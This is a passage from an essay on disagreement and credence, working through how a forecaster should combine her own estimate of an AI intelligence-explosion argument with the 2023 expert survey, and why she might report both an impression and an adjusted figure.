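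Real samples of specialists can show the same effect. Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight more through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The search included papers that argued against an explosion, so critics could enter the sample this way, but researchers who thought the subject too silly to write about could not.

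To separate learning from selection, we would have to know what specialists believed before they began studying the subject. If many had started as sceptics and few believers had become sceptics, their present agreement would mean more. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came close to this test. Most of its sceptics had made their reputations on other subjects, and weeks of study hardly changed their minds. That counts against the idea that anyone who studies the arguments will become a believer, although the project was about catastrophe rather than an intelligence explosion, and it deliberately recruited people who disagreed.

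These tests don't combine into an exact formula, but their effect on the example is easy to calculate if the survey counts as four independent opinions. If the forecaster's study and record make her opinion count as much as three average respondents', her weight is three sevenths and her credence becomes 64%. If selection and incentives reduce it to half a respondent's, her weight is one ninth and her credence becomes 49%. Unless she has evidence that others lack, she would need an exceptional record to stay near 85%.

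### Unusually sceptical views

A credence of 5% in the explosion argument is about as rare as one of 85%. About 6% of the 2023 respondents were at 5% or lower, again assuming an even spread within ranges. Such a sceptic should also move towards the average. Equal weight takes him to 17%, and a weight of one fifth on his own view takes him to 31%, while multiplying the odds moves him away from the average, to 4%. He has to move further than the forecaster did because his odds differ from the survey's by a factor of 14 and hers by a factor of 7.5.

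It is reasonable to dismiss an idea without studying it when a well-tested principle rules it out, as with perpetual-motion machines. But no law of nature rules out a feedback loop in AI research, which sceptics sometimes call too far-fetched to study. Their general reason for doubt is that technologies rarely transform the pace of progress. That supports a low starting credence, but sceptics still need to examine what distinguishes this technology from others.

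He may also have private evidence. An engineer who has watched automated research stall on difficult projects knows something the public doesn't, and companies have little reason to advertise such failures. If he trusts the average researcher's judgement, he should ask how much that evidence would lower her 43% estimate, just as the employee with encouraging results asks how much his would raise it.

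A sceptic's record also needs careful interpretation, because it improves with every year that passes without an explosion. A sceptic's view deserves more weight if it names something measurable that the disagreement depends on. Naam does this by arguing from the length of the tasks that AI completes inside companies. Continued slow growth in that length would support him, and a sudden rise would count against him.

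Academics who fear looking foolish have an incentive to sound sceptical, and so do commentators who have built a reputation on deflating claims about AI. But most people who find the argument for an explosion unconvincing move on to other work, which leaves relatively few to write detailed criticism. The published case against an explosion may therefore be less developed than it would be if as many doubters as believers had worked on it. For the same reason, a count of ten papers for an explosion and two against would be a poor measure of the balance of the evidence.

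### Two numbers instead of one

A forecaster can avoid much confusion by reporting two credences. Her impression is what she would believe from her own reading of the evidence alone, and her adjusted credence also accounts for what others think. Lewis calls them her credence "by my lights" and "all things considered". In the example, her impression is 85%, and she gives it one fifth of the weight, so her adjusted credence is 53%.

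If the forecaster publishes only her adjusted figure, others may count the same opinion twice. Suppose her own impression is 85% and the survey's figure is 43%. She gives them equal weight and publishes 67%. A reader who then gives equal weight to her 67% and the survey's 43% gets 56%. Her figure already included the survey, so the survey received three quarters of the weight. If she had also published her impression, the reader would have combined that with the survey and reached 67%.

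When everyone adjusts toward the average before speaking, they also hide their disagreement. Three people with impressions of 80%, 40% and 30% might all announce 50%. A listener would think they had reached the same conclusion independently, and would have no reason to ask what the person at 80% had noticed.

Keeping separate figures helps with a problem that Elga also mentions. If people can form good opinions by polling their peers, each has less reason to think the question through, and the poll becomes less informative as more people rely on it. A survey that asks for impressions gives respondents a reason to think for themselves. Christensen suspects that research may go better when people defend a variety of theories with more confidence than the evidence warrants. A researcher who keeps two figures can pursue her own theory energetically without believing it more than she should.

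In an interview with the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM, Christensen said he was less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but probably still a bit more confident than conciliation itself allows.

A useful report states the condition and the weight along with both numbers. The forecaster might write: "Assuming that AI does nearly all research, I put the explosion argument at 85% based on my own reading of the evidence. I give that reading one fifth of the weight and the 2023 survey average the rest, which leaves me at 53%." Someone who thinks she deserves more weight can redo the calculation. When a new survey appears, she can revise the 53% and keep the 85%. A new experiment on computing power might change both numbers, because the people she is averaging with can read it too.
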